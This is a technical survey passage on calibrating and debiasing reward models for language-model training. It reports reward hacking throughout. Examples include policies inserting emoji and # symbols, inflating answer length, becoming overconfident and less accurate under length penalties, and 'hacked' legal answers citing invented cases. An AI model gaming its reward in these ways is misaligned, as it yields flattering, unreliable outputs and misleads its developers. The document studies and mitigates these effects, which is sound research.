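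Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then optimized a policy against one model and scored its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the second model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust. The divergence may understate the problem, because models trained on similar data can make the same errors. Human ratings of the trained policies also differed from the reward model's predictions, and the researchers attribute a significant part of this mismatch to how the policies' answers changed during training. Some early policies, for instance, recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the policy's scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the training data.

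Bai and colleagues expected new data to improve calibration at high scores, so they collected comparisons on the latest policy's answers about once a week for five weeks, each time retraining the reward model on old and new data together. In a controlled test with about 44,000 comparisons on each side, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. However, the test compared policies and did not measure calibration, so the improvement could equally have come from better ranking.

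A year later, in *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reported a different error in a 3-billion-parameter reward model they had trained on a version of the same Anthropic data. Its high probabilities were too high and its low ones too low. Score gaps that are too wide cause both errors, because giving one answer in a pair a 95% chance of being preferred means giving the other 5%. (*RewardUQ*, a 2026 comparison of uncertainty methods, counts every pair in both orders when computing calibration errors.) Reward models trained on much the same comparisons can therefore err in opposite directions, so developers have to check each one.

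Dong and colleagues were concerned about calibration because proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for chatbots, responds to the size of rewards. Their own method, RAFT, fine-tunes the policy on the answers that best-of-n sampling picks. It uses only the ranking of answers, so they expected miscalibration to hurt it less. They tested this only indirectly, by adding random noise to the rewards, which is not the same as miscalibration. The noise slowed PPO and lowered the true reward it reached, but hardly affected RAFT. They left the effect of calibration itself to later work.

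RAFT is insensitive to calibration, but this did not protect it from reward hacking. In an early experiment, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon inserted them at random places. In another test, Dong and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter model as the gold reward model and optimized against proxies with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward rose and then fell under both PPO and RAFT. With the smaller proxy, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO, followed by a large decline. The larger proxy agreed better with the gold model, and overoptimization against it was much milder.

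### When the prompts or the answers change

Policy training changes the answers but not the prompts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of changing prompts and answers separately. The study tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on human judgments of English summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarize. It then machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original human judgments. The table gives averages over the three languages.

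| Text (prompt) | Summaries (answers) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the texts lowered accuracy by two points and slightly improved calibration. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by nearly seven points and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than five. If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy and ECE columns gives the average confidence. On that assumption, average confidence was about 87% on the English pairs. It fell to about 81% with translated texts, although accuracy barely changed, and only to about 86% with translated summaries, where accuracy fell most.

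LeVine and colleagues also varied the amount of change by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words in the summaries. They raised the probability of changing each word in steps and ran ten trials. At first, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With heavy garbling, confidence fell too, and calibration became even better than on the original pairs. This improvement is weak evidence that the model is reliable, because a model that merely guesses can also have a low ECE, and the human preferences may no longer apply once both summaries are nonsense. Translation had roughly the same effect as a 15% chance of changing each word, which is well within the range where the model was overconfident.

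Garbling the prompts had much less effect. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected. A likely reason is that both answers share the prompt, so anything a strange prompt adds to both scores cancels out in the comparison. Changing the answers alters the features that distinguish them. The scores may also have depended largely on the summaries' own qualities and little on how well they matched the source text.

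The overconfident range matters most for policy training, because a policy starts with answers that resemble the training data and gradually moves away from them. But LeVine and colleagues did not train a policy, and they tested only one reward model. They also say that random word changes don't represent any real change in the data. Unlike translation, optimization favors answers that the reward model overrates, so the errors after policy training could well be larger.

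They also proposed a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, the energy score:

$$-\log\left(e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}\right)$$

The idea comes from classifiers, whose outputs tend to be lower on inputs unlike their training data. A high energy therefore indicates an unfamiliar pair. In the translation test, a pair with translated summaries had a higher energy than an original pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under optimization, this detector could wrongly treat the answers a policy finds by exploiting a reward model as especially familiar, because those answers have high scores and energy falls as scores rise.

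### Ratings with probabilities attached

Newer methods try to build calibration into the reward model's training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The method needs no additional layer, because a language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token. It takes the probabilities of the nine digits and rescales them to sum to one.

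Training still uses pairs. If $p_c(s)$ is the probability that the chosen answer gets rating $s$, and $p_r(t)$ the probability that the rejected answer gets rating $t$, then the chance that the chosen answer gets the higher rating is

$$P = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t)$$

and the loss is $-\log P$. Suppose the chosen answer gets a 5, 6 or 7 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the rejected answer a 5 or 6 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. A 6 for the chosen answer wins only against a 5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A 7 always wins and contributes 0.3. So $P$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Of the remaining probability, 0.38 belongs to ties and 0.12 to the opposite order. Ties count as failures, so the figures for the two orders do not add up to one, and $P$ is not quite a preference probability in the Bradley-Terry sense.

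Moving probability to a higher rating for the chosen answer, or to a lower rating for the rejected one, never lowers $P$. Training therefore spreads the ratings apart, but this loss doesn't tie a 7 to any particular level of quality. The second version of the method adds that link by using labels that mark each answer as bad, normal or good, and assigning ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 to these levels. For a pair in which a good answer beat a normal one, the basic form of the loss counts only the combinations with the chosen answer at 7–9 and the rejected one at 4–6. The chosen answer has the higher rating in all of these, so the sum reduces to the product of each answer's probability of landing in its range. If those probabilities are 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.7 for the rejected one, the result is 0.56.

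This product stays the same when the chosen answer's probability moves from a rating of 7 to a rating of 9, so training does not push the model to separate answers within a range. To fix this, the researchers use a method they call "region flooding", which enlarges the set of combinations that count, from a square to a triangle on the grid of possible ratings.

On RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, the ECE was 26.72% for the baseline 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.62% for the ordinal version and 5.18% with region flooding. To calculate these figures, the researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good and compared them with labels verified by GPT-4o and human reviewers. This is closer to value calibration on a three-step scale than to probability calibration on preference pairs. The region-flooding version had an advantage because its training used the same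 three kinds of label. The comparison includes no Bradley-Terry model, so it does not show how much the new loss improves calibration over the usual one.

Better calibration did not always come with better ranking. Adding region flooding to the 32-billion-parameter model lowered its RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9, but raised its score on the correctness part of another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 66.1 to 67.3. The researchers blame the drop on noise in the quality labels, most of which an AI system had produced with simple manual correction.

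To produce a reward, the method averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This average cannot exceed 9, which rules out the runaway reward that Kwa and colleagues describe for heavy-tailed scores. A bad answer that gets a 9 would still receive as much reward as a good answer with the same rating.

### Margins for ambiguous pairs

Another approach keeps the Bradley-Terry score but asks for a wider gap on some pairs than on others. In *ChARM* (2025), Fang, Lin and colleagues apply it to chatbots that play fictional characters, where quality is a matter of taste and labels are noisy. They subtract a margin $M$ inside the usual loss:

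$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\left(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - M\right)$$

With a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the margin $M$ is 0, its value in ordinary training. The loss rises to 0.69 if $M$ is 1 and falls to 0.13 if $M$ is −1. Training therefore widens the gap more when the margin is large than when it is small or negative.

Earlier methods often needed people to say how much better the chosen answer was. Fang and colleagues instead take the margin from the reward model itself, which can still generate text:

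$$M = \log \pi(\text{chosen}) - \log \pi(\text{rejected})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability of writing the answer. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, Fang and colleagues treat this as confidence that the label is right. Otherwise, the pair may be ambiguous or mislabeled, and training pushes less on it. A second term in the loss trains the model to keep writing good role-play, since these probabilities would otherwise lose their meaning. Fang and colleagues derive the margin from a difference between two KL divergences and drop two entropy terms because they don't depend on the model's parameters. But these terms can vary from pair to pair, so dropping them changes the margin.

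Such a margin may improve ranking, but it works against probability calibration. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers A to B, and the margin is $m$ when A is the chosen answer. It is then $-m$ when B is. Treating $m$ as fixed, the average loss is lowest at

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + m$$

whereas ordinary training would give the log-odds alone. If annotators are evenly split and $m$ is 1, the best gap is 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula reads as a 73% preference for A. Anyone who wants the actual preference probability has to subtract $m$ first. In the formula as Fang and colleagues write it, the log-probabilities also add up over all the words of an answer, so $m$ can depend on length as well as on confidence.

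Preference ranking improved by a reported 13% over a standard Bradley-Terry model. The improvement also reflects a self-training step, in which the model scores unlabeled pairs and adds a pair to its own training data when the sum of the score gap and margin is large enough. This makes good use of scarce expert labels, but it also adds pairs that the model confidently ranks wrong.

### Chances of success in unfinished reasoning

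A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning before the final answer exists. Developers often read the score as the probability that the language model will reach a correct answer from that step. They can check this without human judges by having the language model continue from the same step many times and measuring how often its answer is correct.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that even leading process reward models overestimated the chance of success on mathematics problems. The overestimation was worst for weaker language models and for hard problems unlike the training data. They attribute this to the fact that the chance of success depends on which language model does the reasoning, and the process reward model does not receive that information. Temperature scaling did not correct the errors adequately.

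Their alternative replaces the model's last layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For a quantile $\beta$, a prediction $q$ and a measured success rate $p$, the loss is

$$\beta \max(0,\, p - q) + (1-\beta) \max(0,\, q - p)$$

For the 10% quantile, a prediction of 0.4 has a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if the measured rate is 0.6, and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 if the measured rate is 0.2. The loss is nine times as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles at a level that the true rate exceeds in about nine cases out of ten. This level is a cautious lower bound, deliberately below the average.

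Park and colleagues use this bound to decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one correct answer is

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

rounded up. For a 95% chance, a process reward model that predicts $p = 0.5$ would call for 5 attempts. If the true probability is 0.1, 5 attempts contain a correct answer only 41% of the time, and the right number is 29. In their experiments, choosing the number this way reduced computing costs while maintaining accuracy.

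As they acknowledge, best-of-n doesn't need calibration to rank answers, so calibration helps here only in choosing $n$. The formula also assumes that the process reward model will rank a correct answer first once there is one. Their method gives the most attempts to the hardest problems, where the uncalibrated models also overestimated success the most. If the calibrated model still ranks answers poorly on those problems, the extra attempts give it more chances to pick a wrong one.

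A later paper, *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), calibrates these models using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for mapping one probability distribution onto another. The method ensures that a higher quantile never gets a smaller value than a lower quantile. It calibrated substantially better than quantile regression where the process reward model already ranked answers reliably. Using the calibrated model to choose the number of samples generally improved results over using an uncalibrated one.

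### Whether offline tests predict the outcome

Most of these studies measure calibration on a fixed set of answers and do not isolate its effect on an optimized policy. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness models were very well calibrated on held-out pairs, but also that reward models became less reliable as policies reached higher scores.

Researchers have also asked whether benchmark results predict how a reward model performs in training. Frick and colleagues designed Preference Proxy Evaluations to make this prediction. They trained language models with different reward models, collected human votes on the results and looked for benchmark measures that correlated with the votes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimized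 policies. They recommend testing each reward model on many comparisons, with answers from a variety of language models. They also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict overoptimization, because a benchmark that predicted it extremely well was worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance.

Calibration on pairs is also a limited guide to best-of-n. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) extend the definition of calibration from pairs to rankings of several answers. They prove that calibrated probabilities for whole rankings imply calibrated probabilities for pairs and for the top places, but not the reverse. Calibration on smaller subsets of answers, such as pairs, does not guarantee calibration for the top places either.

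An invented case makes the difference concrete. Answer A scores 2, and answers B, C and D score 1 each. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A beats each of the others with probability 0.73. The usual extension of the formula to several answers, the Plackett-Luce model, gives the probability that A is the best of the four as

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 3e} \approx 0.48$$

Now suppose 73% of annotators prefer A to B, C and D, and the other 27% prefer all three to A, with no general preference among B, C and D. Every pairwise probability is then exactly right, but A is the favorite of 73% of annotators rather than 48%. The model misses this because it treats the annotators' choices as the result of four separate scores, when here they depend on a single disagreement about A.

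Thies and colleagues applied their measures to reward models on a public benchmark and found that calibration correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with accuracy. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of calibration by comparing existing reward models. If the better calibrated ones were also harder to exploit, their higher accuracy could be the reason.

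## Removing length bias from scores after training

Correcting the scores of one finished reward model and seeing what the corrected scores lead to is a more direct test than comparing different reward models. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this for length bias in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. Policies tend to write much longer answers after reinforcement learning without the content getting better, and earlier researchers had found that a reward based on length alone reproduces most of the improvement that real reward models bring. Huang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean bias correction. Their method requires no retraining or human labels, only a batch of answers with their lengths and scores.

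### Estimating what length adds

The method assumes that the observed score is a sum:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt with its answer, $|x|$ is the answer's length in characters, $r^*$ is the score without the bias, and $b$ is a bonus that depends on length alone. Developers see only $r$ and $|x|$, but they can estimate $b$ from the scores that answers of a given length usually get, provided three assumptions hold.

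The first assumption is independence, meaning that true quality is unrelated to length, so the expected difference in $r^*$ between a long and a short answer is zero. Any trend in the average score with length must then come from the bonus. The second is density, meaning that the batch contains enough answers at every length. The third is smoothness, meaning that the bonus changes slowly with length, so answers of 1,450 and 1,550 characters get nearly the same bonus. A large batch will usually satisfy density and smoothness. The whole argument depends on independence, which scores and lengths alone cannot confirm.

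The simpler of the two estimates is a local average, the mean score of all answers whose length is within $d$ characters of the given answer's length. A small $d$ leaves few answers to average, while a large $d$ mixes answers with different bonuses. Huang and colleagues set $d$ to the average difference in length between the two answers of a pair, and left a pair uncorrected if the window held fewer than ten answers.

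Locally weighted regression is less sensitive to this choice. For each answer, the program takes the one-third of the batch closest to it in length, fits a straight line to those scores with more weight on closer answers, and uses the line's value at the answer's length. The weight is $(1-u^3)^3$, where $u$ is the difference in length divided by the largest difference in that third. This gives a weight of 0.67 at $u = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $u = 0.9$. The program then refits the curve several times, giving less weight to answers far from it, so that a few outliers do not distort it. Correcting 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

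Suppose answer A has 1,500 characters and scores 3.0, while answer B has 600 characters and scores 2.4. The fitted average score is 2.6 at A's length and 1.7 at B's. The corrected margin is

$$(3.0 - 2.4) - (2.6 - 1.7) = 0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$$

so B now wins. It scores 0.7 more than is usual for its length, and A only 0.4 more. No increasing map of the score could reverse the pair, so this correction, unlike temperature scaling, can change which answer best-of-n picks.

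The common alternative is a flat length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per character. Huang and colleagues used 0.001, following earlier work. The penalty gives the same result for this pair, since it subtracts 0.9 points for the 900 extra characters. But reward models differ in scale. If every score were twice as large, the regression would still reverse the pair (1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6), whereas the penalty would leave A ahead (1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3). A flat penalty also worsens the bias of a reward model that already favors short answers, while the regression can correct a bias in either direction.

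### Three experiments

The first experiment used RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. Huang and colleagues corrected the scores of 33 reward models, fitting each model's curve to the 5,970 answers in the test itself. The regression alone raised the benchmark score by 2.93 points on average, though it lowered the scores of five models, by about one point at worst. The headline gain of 3.11 points comes from applying the flat penalty first and then the regression. The two gains should be equal under the algorithm as described, because fitting a locally straight line removes any penalty proportional to length, so the difference presumably comes from some detail of the implementation.

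These gains partly reflect the test set. The shorter answer is the correct choice in 60% of RewardBench pairs, and in 90% of pairs in its difficult chat category. On this test, removing a bonus for length helps even if some of the bonus was deserved. The average gain was largest when the researchers subtracted 1.4 times the fitted bonus, which makes the scores favor short answers.

In the second experiment, reward models ranked 184 language models by their answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Huang and colleagues focused on eight of the ten reward models they had examined, all with a strong length bias. Correction brought the rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. One corrected reward model reached a rank correlation of 0.951 with the Arena ranking of August 2024. The researchers also measured how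 much telling a language model to write in detail or concisely could change its win rate. For the most susceptible reward model, this measure was 37.8% with the flat penalty and 11.8% with the regression.

The third experiment came closest to a test of reward hacking. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the policies, had each written five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair. The researchers then trained the policies on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without running a reward model during training. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval, and the lengths are in characters.

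| Policy and reward model | Win rate, original scores | Win rate, corrected scores | Length, original scores | Length, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The flat penalty achieved win rates of 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX, roughly 70 to 80% of the regression's gain. These win rates are not fully independent evidence for the method, because AlpacaEval also statistically removes the effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts. Eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks provide better evidence. Training on the original scores lowered average performance on these benchmarks, from 63.7 to 55.3 for Gemma with FsfairX, and both length corrections reduced the drop.

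The method also works for features other than length. When the researchers counted headers, lists and bold text instead of characters, the average RewardBench score rose by 1.86 points. Correcting for both length and formatting raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because the two features overlap. The researchers also corrected GPT-4's judgments by converting its preference probabilities into score margins and regressing these on the difference in length. The resulting ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as AlpacaEval's own length-controlled ranking.

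### When longer answers are better

The fitted curve shows the average score at each length, which is the bonus plus the average true quality at that length. If longer answers are better, subtracting the curve removes this quality too. In the example, the curve rises by 0.9 points between 600 and 1,500 characters. If 0.4 of this reflects better content, the bias is only 0.5 and the correct margin is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Answer A should then win, but subtracting the full 0.9 makes it lose. The lack of correlation between corrected scores and length doesn't show that the correction worked, because the regression removes that correlation by construction. Across the 33 reward models, the average correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and it would have fallen this way whether or not the longer answers were better.

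Huang and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail for some sets of prompts, for instance if every prompt asks for brevity. To correct for this, they multiply the fitted bonus by a constant $\gamma$ before subtracting it. In the case just described, the right $\gamma$ would be 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In the DPO experiment they tried values from 0 to 1, and 1 gave the highest win rate for all four pairings. Choosing $\gamma$ requires outside evidence about quality, such as human ratings of short and long answers. A single constant also cannot suit both a request for a haiku and a request for a tutorial. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in process reward models, describes an earlier method that addresses this by separating a length reward from a quality reward and recombining them differently for each query.

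### One curve for all prompts

The correction can also create a bias against length, because the regression pools answers to different prompts while best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose scores run higher on prompts that call for longer answers, by one point per 1,000 characters, but length doesn't affect scores among answers to the same prompt. The pooled curve then rises at close to that rate. If one answer to a prompt is 300 characters longer than another, subtracting the curve lowers the longer answer's score by about 0.3 points relative to the shorter one's.

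Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found this pattern when they tested the method on five reward models with best-of-64 sampling. They fitted the curves on answers to 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on answers to 512 others. Over the pooled answers, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table instead shows the average correlation among answers to the same prompt. Its last column gives results for their own method, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state.

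| Reward model | Uncorrected | Length regression | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 |

The regression helped the older model but left all four newer ones favoring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On grade-school mathematics, the same four ended up favoring longer answers, possibly because harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores, which makes a curve fitted to all the problems together slope down. Average best-of-64 accuracy on these problems was 62.1% without correction, 61.2% with the regression and 62.8% with the direction removed. Most of the drop with the regression came from one reward model,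 whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Subtracting each prompt's average score and length before fitting the curve should avoid much of this problem.

Fein and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, which was not uniformly better. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, their method's AlpacaEval choices won only 46% of length-controlled comparisons against the uncorrected model's choices. But their results fit a pattern in the original study, where the most biased reward models gained the most. Developers have since trained reward models to ignore length, sometimes overcorrecting. In a separate test, the newer models were less likely to prefer a correct answer over an incorrect one when the correct answer was wordy. A length correction has less bias to remove from such models and is more likely to make their scores worse.

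### Training against a corrected score

The DPO experiment labeled a fixed set of answers once, but in reinforcement learning the policy could move to lengths that were rare when the developer fitted the curve and exploit whatever bias remains. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tests length correction with a different reward for solving mathematics problems, the score of a critic, which is a network trained to predict how well an answer will do. This critic favored short answers. The researchers trained policies with four strengths of length correction, and answer length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34% as the strength increased. The policy with full correction reached the highest accuracy, 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 25.0% for a policy trained on correct-answer labels. However, its answers grew until they reached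 the training limit. Removing the measured bias from a score evidently does not guarantee that a policy's answers will stay the same length.

Rewards can also be corrected within each prompt during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rewards rescaled relative to the group, length rose only to 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers first grew longer and then shrank.

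Other researchers remove the bias when they train the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several such methods, including ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality and discards the length output before policy training. Training-time methods do not always remove all of the bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method still left a correlation of 0.468 between score and length on one benchmark, although policies trained against the resulting reward model kept their reasoning and knowledge skills.

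A policy may also respond to a length correction by exploiting another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. At the strongest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change in any setting, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty worked.

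The exponential tilt explains how this can happen. If the features of an answer are jointly normal under the reference policy, subtracting $\lambda$ points per unit of length changes the average of any other feature by

$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{feature})$$

Hedging takes words, so confident answers tend to be shorter. A length penalty therefore makes answers more confident even if the reward model's scores don't depend on confidence. The effect would be larger if the Skywork model also scored confident answers higher. The experiment used a flat penalty, and Fein and colleagues found that this reward model already gave lower scores to wordy correct answers in mathematics. The penalty may therefore have been too strong, and a gentler correction might do less damage.

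Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the tester knows every answer's gold reward. Their proof constructs four reference policies for which a reward model and its correction look identical on the test set, but the optimized policies differ in whether quality rises and whether another feature shifts. They recommend using best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run and tracking several features along with quality. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence this check requires.

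### Editing the output layer

All these methods need someone to name the feature first. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) starts from examples of failure instead. Its benchmark contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one. Many pairs are on legal questions, where the hacked answer may cite invented cases, reverse the burden of proof or drop necessary caveats. The legal answers in a pair have nearly the same length (the average word-count ratio is 1.01), so a length correction would have almost no effect on their scores.

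HARVE uses the fact that the last layer of a typical reward model is linear. The score is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the internal state at the end of the answer and $w$ a fixed list of weights. For each of the three or four kinds of hack that fool a reward model most often, the researchers collect the training pairs in which it preferred the hacked answer. They average the difference in $h$ between the hacked and the good answers to get a direction for that kind. The edited weights are

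$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by these directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Nothing else in the network changes. With a single direction and $\alpha = 1$, this is mathematically the same operation as removing that direction from the internal state, as Fein and colleagues do.

Across eight reward models, the edit reportedly raised the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher by 21 points on the targeted kinds of hack, though the figures in the paper's table average 24. Fine-tuning on the same examples gained much less. On other kinds of hack, the edit helped five models and slightly hurt three. The directions also capture more than style. Removing only the part related to length, polish and confident presentation did not help on average, removing only the rest gained 5 points, and removing the full directions gained 17. However,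 some directions were estimated from as few as three pairs in which the bad answer scored higher.

The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. At $\alpha = 1$, moving an answer along a hacking direction no longer affects its score. Above 1, the reward model penalizes what it used to reward, and at 2.5 the penalty is one and a half times the original reward. This penalty may improve accuracy on a test in which every wrong answer contains the hack, but a policy trained against the edited score could learn to overdo the opposite of the hack, for example by adding needless caveats. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited models in reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

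## Scoring answers relative to a reference policy before reinforcement learning

Length correction and HARVE both require the developer to know which feature causes the reward model's mistakes or to have examples of them. A developer who has neither can still sample answers from the reference policy to see what scores are normal for a given prompt. An answer that scores far above all of these samples is either unusually good or overrated. Several training methods use this comparison to limit how much a policy can gain from extreme scores.

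### Percentile scores as rewards

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train policies on percentile scores, which they call calibrated rewards. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the score is

$$C(x, y) = P\big(r(x, z) < r(x, y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(r(x, z) = r(x, y)\big)$$

where $z$ is an answer to the same prompt from the reference policy. Ties count half.

The percentile score always lies between 0 and 1, and an answer with a higher raw score never gets a lower percentile. Applying an increasing function to the raw scores, such as doubling or cubing them, leaves the percentiles unchanged. If no two answers to a prompt have the same raw score, the reference policy's percentile scores are uniformly distributed. A tenth of its answers then fall between 0.8 and 0.9, for every prompt and every reward model.

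Percentile scores are uniformly distributed under the reference policy, which makes the effect of training predictable. A policy's average percentile score is its win rate against the reference policy, as scored by the reward model. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty with a small weight $\beta$, this win rate is about $1 - \beta$ and the KL divergence is about $\log(1/\beta) - 1$. These are 90% and 1.3 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, and 99% and 3.6 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. With raw scores, both figures depend on the reward model and the prompt.

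Percentile scores also limit how much more likely a single answer can become. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the uniform distribution to work out the constant that makes the ideal policy's probabilities sum to one, which gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\exp(C(x, y)/\beta)}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

For the highest-scoring answer, the ratio is about $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, no answer becomes more than about 10 times as likely, and an answer with the median score becomes 15 times less likely. A worthless answer that has the top score and a probability of one in 10,000 would rise to at most 0.1% of the policy's answers, or 1% with $\beta = 0.01$. With raw scores, the same answer could make up nearly all of the policy's answers if its score were far enough above the rest.

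Percentile scores provide this protection but discard the size of the gaps between raw scores. Suppose the reward model scores all answers to "What is the capital of France?" between 4.00 and 4.02, because they all say Paris. Percentile scoring spreads these answers over the whole range from 0 to 1, just as it does for a prompt where scores run from −3 to 4. The policy then has as much incentive to gain 0.02 points on the first prompt as 7 points on the second, even though a difference of 0.02 may reflect only punctuation or length.

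Matrenok and colleagues wanted the constant because it lets a developer use the formula to compute a target probability for every answer, which turns training into an ordinary regression on stored answers. For many raw rewards, estimating the constant from samples is impractical. With normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Their method raised a Llama model's average pass rate on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. It also showed less length bias than DPO on chat tasks. The percentiles are probably not the reason, because REBEL, a method that trains on differences between raw scores, also showed less length bias than DPO. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the lower bias to using the reward model's scores directly instead of converting them into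 preferences.

### Estimating a percentile from 100 answers

The exact percentile would require every answer the reference policy could give. Balashankar and colleagues instead sample $K = 100$ answers per prompt before training and count how many of them the new answer matches or beats. A standard inequality in statistics bounds the error. With 95% confidence, the largest gap between the estimated and true percentiles for a prompt is at most

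$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2K}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{200}} \approx 0.136$$

This bound covers all possible answers to the prompt at once, so the typical error for one answer is smaller, about 0.05 near the median. Halving the bound takes four times as many reference answers.

Any answer that outscores all 100 reference answers gets an estimate of 1, whether its raw score is 0.1 or 50 points above the best of them. An answer with a true percentile of 0.99 has a 37% chance of beating all 100, and one with a true percentile of 0.999 has a 90% chance. Capping the estimate at 1 removes the incentive to push scores to extremes, but also the incentive to improve an answer that already beats all 100. With $\beta = 0.01$, the ideal policy would often reach this cap, since about 63% of its answers fall in the top 1% of the reference policy's score distribution.

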